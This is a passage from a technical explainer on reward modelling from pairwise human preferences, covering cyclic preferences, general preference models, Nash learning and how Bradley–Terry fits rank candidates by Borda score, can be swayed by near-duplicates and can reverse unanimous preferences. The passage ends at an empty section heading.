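Cycles are easier to measure when language models do the judging. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found cycles in 4.7 percent of the testable triples of long answers when GPT-4o was the judge, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. These rates are weak evidence about human judges, but they matter to developers who train reward models on AI feedback. A language model may also switch between several consistent orderings from one judgment to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that pooling such judgments can create cycles, much as pooling judgments from different annotators does.

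### Models that score pairs

A model can represent cycles if it scores pairs instead of single responses. The simplest approach is to give a language model the prompt and both responses and train it to predict the annotator's choice. Comparing all pairs among 16 responses then takes 120 runs of the network. The prediction can also change when the two responses swap places in the input.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their *general preference model*. The network processes each response once and gives it a vector. In the simplest version, the vector has two entries, and the log-odds that an annotator prefers a to b are

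s(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping a and b reverses the function's sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. Mathematicians call such a function *skew-symmetric*. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists had already used such functions to generalize expected utility.

The formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from a to b. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, therefore reproduce the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to r(a) − r(b), which is Bradley–Terry. For vectors with more entries, the formula is a sum of several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt. Vectors with 2k entries can in principle represent any pairwise log-odds among 2k responses.

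Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. With a two-billion-parameter encoder, accuracy rose from 74.9 percent for Bradley–Terry to 82.3 percent for the best of four vector lengths. With an eight-billion-parameter encoder, it rose from 90.6 to 91.9 percent. RewardBench items pair one preferred response with one rejected response, so they contain no cycles, and a single score could get all of them right. The gains must therefore come from something other than the ability to express cycles. Perhaps the larger output layer was easier to train.

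A direct test used four datasets of cyclic preferences constructed from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on several qualities. In one dataset, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The general preference model reached 100 percent accuracy on all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry reached between 50 and 63 percent. This gap is expected because any ranking gets at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. The result confirms that the general preference model can learn cycles, but not that annotators have cyclic preferences.

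Bakshi and colleagues found that a general preference model reduced the prediction loss on held-out Arena votes by only about 0.02 percent at most. It did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots that weren't compared in its training data. We would expect this if the true preferences among the chatbots contain few cycles.

The general preference model can also have trouble with ordinary rankings, such as when one response beats every member of a cycle. With two entries per vector, a response beats exactly those that lie less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. The responses it beats all lie within the same half turn, so they form an order, not a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors allow some such cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle that the model can't represent together with a response that beats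 all its members.

Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward to the skew-symmetric term:

s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + (skew-symmetric term)

A response that beats every response in a cycle then gets a high enough r. Singh and Davidov use the same division into scores and cycles. On RewardBench 2, it raised accuracy by a modest 1.23 points with the two-billion-parameter encoder.

### Choosing a response without a ranking

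A pairwise preference model predicts which of two responses people will prefer, but it doesn't determine which response to give. When preferences form a cycle, every response in the cycle loses to another, so the developer needs a further rule for choosing one.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, treats the choice as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and the one whose response the annotator prefers wins. The developer looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

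max over π, min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

No policy can guarantee more than half the wins, because the opponent can copy it, and the solution guarantees exactly half. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) points out that this solution is the same as the *maximal lottery*, a voting rule from the 1960s that picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

If one response beats all the others, the solution always gives that response. In the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, it gives each response a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that this even mixture represents people's preferences better than always choosing the same response when none beats all the others.

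The mixture is less intuitive when the cycle is uneven. Suppose 40 percent of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 20 percent rank them B, C, A, and 40 percent rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 80 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. The Nash policy chooses C 60 percent of the time and A and B 20 percent each. A has the highest average win rate, so a fitted score ranks it first if annotators compare all pairs equally often (as the next section explains). But a policy that always chose A would lose to C 60 percent of the time.

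Winning half the time is a weak guarantee for a user. In the even cycle, for every response the policy might give, two thirds of annotators would prefer a particular alternative. The policy also gives different answers to the same question, which may be fine for a poem but awkward for medical advice. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a different game, in which one policy moves first and the other responds to it.

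A language model can produce too many responses for the game to be solved exactly, so training approximates the solution through self-play. Zhang and colleagues generate several responses from the current policy, compute each one's average log-odds of being preferred to the others, and make those with high averages more likely. This average is again a single number per response, but it changes as the policy changes.

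On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses, three rounds of training with the general preference model gave a higher win rate than training with Bradley–Terry in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But its responses were longer, and in all four settings its win rate was lower once the benchmark corrected for length. With the larger reward model and the training method proposed alongside the general preference model, the average response grew to 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 under Bradley–Terry.

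## What does the fit recover when its assumptions are false?

Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry reward without knowing whether any single score can reproduce their annotators' preferences. When none can, the predicted probabilities still converge as data accumulate, to values that depend on the true preference probabilities, the reward class, and how often annotators compared each pair.

### The closest available probabilities

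Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fit is a projection. Of all the functions in the reward class, it is the one whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. Their measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If annotators prefer a to b with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

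KL(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The penalty for predicting q when the true preference probability is p is the KL divergence of q from p, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. An error of the same size is penalized more when p is near 0 or 1. Predicting 0.5 when the truth is 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.02, but predicting 0.9 when the truth is 1 gives 0.105. Pairs on which annotators nearly all agree therefore strongly influence the fit.

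Write w(a, b) for the share of all comparisons that are between a and b. Minimizing the expected logistic loss is then the same as minimizing

Σ w(a, b)·KL(p(a, b)‖q(a, b))

where the sum runs over pairs. To see why, take one pair. A comparison costs −ln q when a wins, which has probability p, and −ln(1 − q) when b wins, so the average cost is −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q). This equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of the choice, −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). The entropy doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the divergences affect which parameters are best.

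If some function in the class reproduces the true probabilities, every divergence can be zero, and the fit recovers the probabilities for all the pairs that annotators compare. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that the average divergence is as low as the class allows. The reward may rank a particular pair in the wrong order if that improves the predictions for other pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 16 items. They altered some Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no set of scores could match them, without changing the projection. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the projection in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. More comparisons would reduce the first error towards zero, but part of the second would remain.

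### When Bradley–Terry is exact

Pukdee and colleagues restate the loop-sum condition from the previous section in terms of win frequencies. For each pair (a, b), they divide how often a beats b by how often b beats a. Bradley–Terry is exact if and only if there is a positive function h such that this ratio equals h(a)/h(b) for every pair.

One way to satisfy the condition is to draw the winner and the loser independently for each prompt. If p₊(a) is the probability of drawing a as the winner and p₋(a) the probability of drawing it as the loser, the reward is

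r(a) = ln(p₊(a)/p₋(a))

A response that makes up 6 percent of the winners and 2 percent of the losers gets a reward of ln 3, or 1.10.

Developers can build comparison pairs by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones, as *Nemotron-Cascade* did for nearly half of its pairs. The reward then measures how much likelier the good generator was than the bad one to write a response. This includes any differences in style between the two generators, so even an exact fit can be a poor guide to what people want.

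The paper advises suspicion when one response in a pair is an edited version of the other, because the two are then not independent. But independence is sufficient, not necessary. If no response appears in more than one pair, the comparisons form no loops, and separate scores for each response can match any probabilities other than 0 and 1.

### Margin and connectivity

How quickly the fit learns to rank responses correctly depends partly on the *margin*, the size of the true reward gap between two responses. An error in the estimated gap can reverse their order only if it is larger than the margin.

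The second quantity, *connectivity*, measures how well the compared pairs cover the responses that the developer wants to rank. Any two functions in the reward class have a mean squared difference on the compared pairs and another on the responses to be ranked. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first to the second over all choices of two functions. It is zero in the earlier example where the comparisons couldn't separate accuracy from brevity. For a linear reward, it reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features.

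Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy when the target reward is inside the class. For any k, accuracy is at least the share of pairs with a margin of k or more, minus a term that is proportional to 1/(k²·connectivity) and shrinks as data accumulate. They then trained four linear rewards on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested all four on UltraFeedback.

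| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but does better than both safety datasets, which fits the theory. However, PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The datasets also differ in their annotators and instructions, and another reward model supplied the test labels, so four results are weak evidence about the cause. In simulations, low connectivity was consistently accompanied by poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

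### Free scores and the Borda ranking

In the simplest case, each candidate has its own free score, as in chess ratings, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. The fit then ranks the candidates by *Borda score*, the average probability that a candidate is preferred to the others. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, although Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the result to Zermelo, who assumed that the model was true.

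For n candidates, write B(a) for the Borda score of a. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b) = (n − 1)·B(a)

where both sums run over the other candidates b. The predicted win rate of each candidate therefore equals its actual win rate. Now add σ(0) = ½ to the left side, as if a were also compared with itself. The left side becomes f(r(a)), where

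f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c))

and c runs over all n candidates. This function is the same for every candidate, and it is strictly increasing. A candidate with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to RLHF and proves it with a penalty on squared rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of r(a) to f(r(a)), and the sum is still increasing in r(a).

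Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fit ranks B first, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so a single score could rank the answers A, B, C, as the majority does. But any score that doesn't put B above A has an average divergence of at least 0.116, compared with 0.111 for the fit. The unanimous preference for B over C raises B's reward, and ranking A and B correctly would worsen the other predictions more than it would improve the prediction for that pair.

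Some people would defend this result because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 percent rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda favours broadly acceptable candidates, and its critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a third of the majority said they preferred C to B, B's Borda score would fall below 0.6 and A would come first.

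The Borda ranking can also differ from a ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The information bothers them only slightly and helps a minority a great deal, but the fit favours leaving it out. In effect, the Borda score replaces each person's utility for an answer with the percentile at which that person ranks it among all the candidate answers, so it ignores any strength of feeling that the percentile doesn't capture. The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer.

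No method can recover a population's average reward from pooled comparisons alone when people's rewards differ. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) constructs two populations that each choose a over b a third of the time. In the first, everyone's reward for b is higher by 0.69. In the second, one half can favour b by 6.91 while the other half favours a by 0.69, which gives b an average advantage of 3.11. The pooled data are the same for both populations, so the fit returns a gap of 0.69 for each.

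A dataset can combine judgments made under different instructions, as well as judgments from different people. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data, and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52.4 percent of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7 percent, and the combined model for 25.1 percent. The combined model's reward is a compromise between the two instructions, but this result doesn't show that it follows the Borda rule.

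### How often each pair is compared

The result in the example with A, B and C depends on weighting the three pairs equally. The rewards change if annotators compare A with B more often than either of the other pairs.

| Comparisons of A and B per comparison of each other pair | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |

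When the ratio is above 2, the fit ranks A first, even though each pair's preference probability is unchanged. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the ratio would affect only the precision of the estimates.

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for unequal weights that arise when both candidates in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The fit then ranks candidates by a weighted Borda score, which is the probability of beating a random draw from that distribution. Comparing A with B twice as often has the same effect as drawing A and B twice as often as C. A and B then both have a weighted score of 0.56, which is why they tie.

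For a language model, the responses being compared usually come from that model or from other models. A response therefore gets a high reward if annotators tend to prefer it to what those models usually write. If the developer collects new pairs from a later version of the model, the ranking of responses may change even if the annotators' preferences don't.

No equally simple rule covers weights that don't come from such draws. Each candidate's predicted wins still match its actual wins, but these are counted against its own set of opponents, so two candidates with the same win rate can get different rewards if one faced stronger opponents.

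One can instead choose the target first and then estimate it. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) define scores directly from the preference probabilities, so the choice of pairs affects only how accurately one can estimate them. The target can be the Borda score, which stays at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in the example however often annotators compare A with B. It can also be a projection of the log-odds with equal weight on every pair, which gives the same scores as Singh and Davidov's method of separating scores from cycles. This projection doesn't exist in the example, because the unanimous preference for B over C has infinite log-odds.

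The method can use any machine-learning model to predict the preference probabilities, and then corrects for bias in the predictions. It requires that every pair has some chance of being labeled for every prompt, and that, given the prompt, this chance doesn't depend on the outcome. That is feasible for a leaderboard with a fixed list of chatbots, but not for all the responses a chatbot might write.

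### Near-duplicate candidates

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so a dataset may contain more copies of one candidate than of another. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this can change which candidate ranks first. In their example, 40 percent of annotators lean towards the ranking A, B, C, 30 percent towards C, A, B and 30 percent towards B, C, A, all with some noise. The table gives the sum of each candidate's win probabilities, counting a comparison with itself as ½.

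| Candidate | Total with A, B and C | Total after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.91 |

B beats C 64 percent of the time, but A beats C only 45 percent of the time. The copy therefore adds mostly wins for B and mostly losses for A, so B overtakes A.

A developer can merge exact copies before fitting. Near-copies are harder to handle because any cut-off for merging would treat a pair of responses just inside it differently from a pair just outside it. Procaccia and colleagues therefore require *robustness to approximate clones*, which means that if a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must get almost the same reward, and the rewards of the existing responses must hardly change.

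They achieve this by giving each candidate a weight that reflects how isolated it is. The weight is the probability that the candidate is the nearest one to a random point in a fixed region of feature space. If the region is a square with candidates at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last candidate at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025, so their combined weight is slightly more than the original had alone.

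The weighted loss multiplies each pair's term by the weights of both candidates. It has the same form as the loss when the two candidates are drawn independently, so with free scores the fit ranks by weighted Borda score. If C and its copy each get half of C's old weight, A ranks first again.

Procaccia and colleagues compared the standard and weighted fits on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave the highest average reward to descriptions of romance, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, it favoured art. The weighted fit barely changed. Both fits used neural networks, so the sensitivity to copies isn't limited to models that give each response a free score. But the researchers built the datasets to show the problem, and they don't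 conclude how common it is in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, which preference datasets rarely have, so they suggest grouping similar responses first.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance, because the proof assumes that people's rewards change only gradually as the features change. Two answers that differ by one digit of a phone number may have nearly identical embeddings, even though only one is useful. As Halpern and colleagues note, the developer must now decide when two responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

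The choice of region also matters, because the weighted Borda score is roughly the win rate against a response drawn uniformly from that region. For the Paris descriptions, the region was a cube in embedding space. Most of that cube is probably far from any real text, and it is hard to see why volume in it should determine how much a response counts. Other regions gave similar results in that experiment, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

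### Annotators with limited attention

The fit can also go wrong when all annotators would agree if they thought carefully. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, supposes that an annotator chooses a over b with log-odds

s(a, b) = η + β·(R(a) − R(b))

Here R is the reward the annotator would assign on reflection, β measures how much of the difference in R the annotator notices, and η covers influences unrelated to that difference, such as the order of presentation. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair. An even split may then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error few annotators notice.

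Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 on reflection, and η is zero. Annotators easily see that C is worse than B, but the flaws that make B and C worse than A are harder to notice.

| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Probability for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |

The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly puts B first. If β were the same for every pair, the fit would return the true rewards multiplied by β, and the ranking would be correct.

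These probabilities are almost the same as in the earlier example, where 40 percent of annotators ranked A last, so we can't tell from pooled comparisons whether people want different things or have overlooked something. Xing proves that if η can take any value for each pair, every reward is compatible with the data. If η is known to be zero and β is positive, the majority on each pair still gives the true order, and the error comes from fitting Bradley–Terry.

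Bradley–Terry can represent annotators' preferences perfectly even when the annotators are biased. If they have a constant bias towards concise answers, the bias adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, depending on its length, and the fitted reward includes that amount. A good fit therefore isn't evidence that the annotators were unbiased.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. The number of comparisons needed to tell which of two answers is better grows as 1/β² when β is small. For a true gap of 1 and an error rate of at most 5 percent, Xing's lower bound is 4 comparisons if β is 1 and 325 if β is 0.1. Giving annotators more time or better tools may therefore help more than collecting more labels.

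To look for signs of uneven attention, Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where Bradley–Terry was true. The difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but using a single score lost only about 0.001 bits of information per vote after correcting for noise. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but as Xing acknowledges, so would pooling votes from different people and prompts.

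### Shared parameters

The projection theorem holds for any reward class, because its proof uses only the predicted probabilities. A linear reward or a neural network that reaches the global minimum of its loss is still the closest member of its class. But the Borda theorem relies on adjusting each candidate's score separately, which shared parameters don't allow.

For a linear reward with equal weights on all pairs, setting the derivative to zero gives one equation per feature:

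Σ x_j(a)·(B̂(a) − B(a)) = 0

The sum runs over all candidates, x_j(a) is the value of feature j, and B̂(a) is candidate a's average predicted probability of winning. With free scores, B̂(a) must equal B(a) for every candidate. Here the fit can overestimate some candidates and underestimate others, as long as the errors cancel for each feature.

As before, 60 percent of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. If a single feature describes the answers, with values 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the fitted weight is 0.58 and the model's ranking is A, B, C. This ranking happens to agree with the majority, but not with the Borda scores.

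If the feature's values are instead 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the fitted weight is 0.13 and the ranking is B, C, A. This puts C above A, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to C, and A's Borda score is 0.6 while C's is 0.2. The only other strict ranking this feature allows is A, C, B, which puts C above B even though every annotator prefers B to C.

Fitting a more flexible function can give nearly the same result as fitting a separate score to each candidate. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated candidates described by one number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a candidate's utility equaled its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so average utility always rose with the number. But a candidate at 0.9 had a Borda score of only about 0.5, compared with about 0.89 for one at 0.79. The fitted reward followed the Borda scores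 closely.

When each candidate has its own free score and each annotator has a consistent ranking, the fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats each of the remaining candidates at least as often as b does, so a has the higher Borda score. A linear reward with several features can reverse a unanimous preference, even when some choice of weights would rank the pair correctly.

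## Why can a linear reward reverse a unanimous preference?

Ge and colleagues proved that a fitted linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference under a broad family of loss functions. Their theorem concerns two requirements from voting theory. *Unanimity*, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one candidate to another, the preferred candidate gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if a linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward produces that ranking.

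### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose each annotator has a linear reward of their own, compares every pair of candidates and always picks the one that scores higher under that reward. For each annotator who prefers a to b, the total loss includes the term ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), and the developer chooses the weights that minimize the total. For the logistic loss, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^t). The theorem states that the fit violates both requirements for some set of candidates and annotators if ℓ meets two conditions:

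- ℓ takes some value lower than ℓ(0).
- ℓ is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing.

The first condition excludes losses such as max(0, t), which reach their minimum when all weights are zero and all candidates tie. The second condition holds for the logistic, probit, hinge and exponential losses, and for squared error against a target gap. The theorem doesn't cover nonconvex losses.

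The reversal happens even though the annotators make no mistakes and the data cover every pair equally, and collecting more comparisons would not prevent it. A linear reward can always produce a ranking that respects unanimity, because each annotator's own weights do. Ge and colleagues contrast their theorem with Noothigattu and colleagues' earlier finding that Bradley–Terry satisfies unanimity when each candidate's score can be set freely.

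With free scores, the fit always respects a unanimous preference, but this guarantee is lost when candidates have to share weights. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with free scores, as in the earlier example where 60 percent of annotators preferred A to B and the fit ranked B first.

### A counterexample with six candidates

The proof starts with three candidates, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of the annotators have weights (1, 1), which give a, b and c rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The other third have weights (−1, 0), which give rewards of −2, −1 and 0. The two groups rank the candidates in opposite orders, so two thirds prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c.

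When three candidates' feature vectors don't lie on a line, two weights can produce any reward gaps between them, so the Bradley–Terry fit is the same as if each candidate had its own free score. The rewards are 0 for c, about 0.47 for b and about 0.94 for a. Since θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a), the weights are about 0.47 for the first feature and about 0 for the second, although two thirds of the annotators value the second feature and nobody dislikes it.

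The groups don't agree on any pair of these three candidates, so the fit has not yet reversed a unanimous preference. It does so if we add c′, a near-copy of c at (−ε, 1.5ε) for a small positive ε. The larger group gives c′ a reward of −ε + 1.5ε = 0.5ε, and the smaller group gives it ε. Both groups give c a reward of 0, so everyone prefers c′. But the fitted weights (0.47, 0) give c′ a reward of −0.47ε, which ranks it below c.

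A developer would refit the reward with c′ in the data, and the new comparisons might correct the weights. The proof therefore also adds near-copies of a and b, called a′ and b′, each shifted by (−ε, 0), so that every original has one copy. If ε is below 1, the larger group ranks the six candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and the smaller group ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. They agree that c′ is better than c and disagree about the other 14 pairs. Refitting the weights to all 15 pairs gives these results:

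| ε | Reward of c′ minus reward of c | Predicted share who prefer c′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.004 | 49.9% |
| 0.05 | −0.014 | 49.7% |
| 0.10 | −0.005 | 49.9% |
| 0.20 | +0.077 | 51.9% |

The true share is 100 percent in every row. The new pair moves the weights in the right direction, to about (0.37, 0.21) when ε is 0.1, but the fitted reward for c′ stays below that for c until ε reaches about 0.11.

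The reversal holds for every small enough ε because the loss changes continuously with ε. When ε is zero, each copy coincides with its original. Each of the three original comparisons then appears four times, and comparing a copy with its original adds only a constant to the loss, so the best weights are still (0.47, 0). Weights can score c′ at least as high as c only if θ₂ is at least two thirds of θ₁. At ε = 0, the loss for any such weights, summed over the pairs and averaged over annotators, is at least 0.013 above the minimum. Making ε slightly positive changes the loss of any given weights by an amount proportional to ε. If ε is small enough, these changes are too small to offset the 0.013 difference, so the best weights must still score c′ below c.

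This argument works only if the weights are bounded, since very large weights would turn even a tiny ε into a large change in the loss. The annotators' disagreement bounds them because large weights would put a large reward gap on some disputed pair, and one of the two groups' comparisons would then add a large loss. Ge and colleagues complete the step with Berge's maximum theorem, which describes how the minimizers of a continuous function change when the function changes slightly.

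The same example violates pairwise majority consistency. The larger group's ranking matches the majority preference on every pair, and the weights (1, 1) produce that ranking, but the fitted reward swaps its last two candidates.

The size needed for the larger group depends on the loss function. Under the hinge loss, many weights tie for best if the larger group is two-thirds of the total. If it is 70 percent, the best weights for a, b and c are exactly (1, 0), and for small ε the fit again puts c′ below c.

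Nasipuri and colleagues note that the original proof contains a wrong weight vector, and that the theorem holds once it is corrected. The error appears to be in the larger group's ranking. The original proof shifts c′ by (−ε, δε), with δ below 1, and gives this group weights of (1, 1), so c′ scores (δ − 1)ε. That is negative, so the group would prefer c, and the preference for c′ would not be unanimous. Weights of (1, 2/δ) give the intended ranking. The version above keeps (1, 1) and uses a larger shift instead.

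Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a smaller counterexample, which duplicates only one candidate, also works. With only a, b, c and c′, the fitted weights approach (0.36, 0.16) as ε shrinks, and c′ still scores lower than c. Three candidates that don't lie on a line are too few, because two weights can then produce any differences between their scores.

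### Short differences and limited weights

Hollender and Kraiczy reduce the problem to a single annotator to find the cause. If that annotator has a linear reward and the fitted weights can grow freely, no reversal occurs. Lengthening the annotator's own weight vector brings the loss as close to zero as we like, but weights that rank any pair wrongly can't do this. The result changes if something limits the length of the weights.

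Suppose the annotator has weights (0.5, 1) and the candidates are X = (1, 0), Y = (−0.1, 0.1) and Z = (0, 0). Their rewards are 0.5, 0.05 and 0, so the annotator ranks them X, Y, Z. If the fitted weight vector must have length 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.06), which ranks Y below Z. The table compares this fit with (0.45, 0.89), the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as the annotator's weights.

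| Pair, preferred candidate first | Gap at (1.00, 0.06) | Loss | Gap at (0.45, 0.89) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| X and Y | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Y and Z | −0.09 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Pointing the weight vector in the annotator's direction would rank all three pairs correctly and lower the loss on Y and Z by 0.07, but it would raise the loss on each of the other two pairs by about 0.2. The gain on Y and Z is small because their features are so similar that no weight vector of length 1 can separate their rewards by more than 0.14. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a finite budget, which the fit uses mostly on pairs with long feature differences and on directions that many pairs share.

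Developers often limit the weights to deal with separable data, as described earlier. A ridge penalty strong enough to shorten the weight vector to length 1 would give exactly the result in the table. Gradient descent that starts from zero moves first in the direction (1, 0), so stopping it very early would also leave Y below Z. A reversal can therefore happen even with one perfectly consistent annotator.

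Disagreement among annotators has the same effect, even without a penalty. When two thirds prefer one candidate of a pair, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69, and rises on either side. If the feature differences of the disputed pairs span the whole feature space, this limits how far the weights can grow in any direction. Fitting a unanimous pair can then require changing the direction of the weights, not just their length, which raises the loss on the disputed pairs.

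How much a pair can change the weights depends on its feature difference and on how often it appears. The feature difference between c′ and c is only about 1.8ε long, so the pair contributes little to the gradient. If ε is 0.01, annotators would have to compare c′ with c roughly 11 times as often as every other pair before the fit ranked the two correctly.

Halpern and colleagues give a similar explanation. Each comparison influences both the order of two candidates and the size of the gap between their scores. If every candidate has its own free score, the model can widen one gap without affecting unrelated pairs. A linear reward uses the same weights for all candidates, so widening the gaps along one direction of feature space can reverse the order of a pair that differs along another.

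### Is the reversed pair always nearly tied?

In the six-candidate example, the fitted rewards of c′ and c differ in the wrong direction by at most about 0.014. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the two candidates as differing only by a vanishing perturbation. This might suggest that reversals can only affect pairs that hardly matter.

That doesn't follow, because a near-tie in the fitted reward may not be a near-tie for the annotators. The comparisons record only which candidate each person prefers. If the larger group had weights (1, 10) instead of (1, 1), its ranking of the six candidates and the fit would both be the same. But at ε = 0.1 its members would value c′ above c by 1.4, more than the gap of 1 they see between a and b.

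The reversed gap can also be much larger for responses outside the data. The weights fitted to a, b and c alone are (0.47, 0), and two new responses might have features that differ by (−2, 3). All annotators prefer the first response, which the larger group values more by 1 and the smaller group by 2. But its fitted reward is 0.94 lower, so the model predicts that only 28 percent of annotators prefer it.

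Hollender and Kraiczy therefore extend unanimity from the compared candidates to every possible difference in features. If the annotators agree on at least one direction, the fitted weights meet this stronger requirement exactly when they are a sum of nonnegative multiples of the annotators' weight vectors, with at least one multiplier positive. Any such sum of (1, 1) and (−1, 0) has a second weight at least as large as the first. The weights (0.47, 0) don't, so the fit to a, b and c violated the requirement even before c′ was added. Adding this near-copy only makes the violation appear among the compared candidates, and ε is too small for the addition to correct the weights.

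Large reversals should still be uncommon if new responses resemble the compared ones, because pairs that differ by something like (−2, 3) would then appear in the data, and long differences strongly affect the fit. The risk is greater when further training moves the policy towards responses that annotators never saw.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

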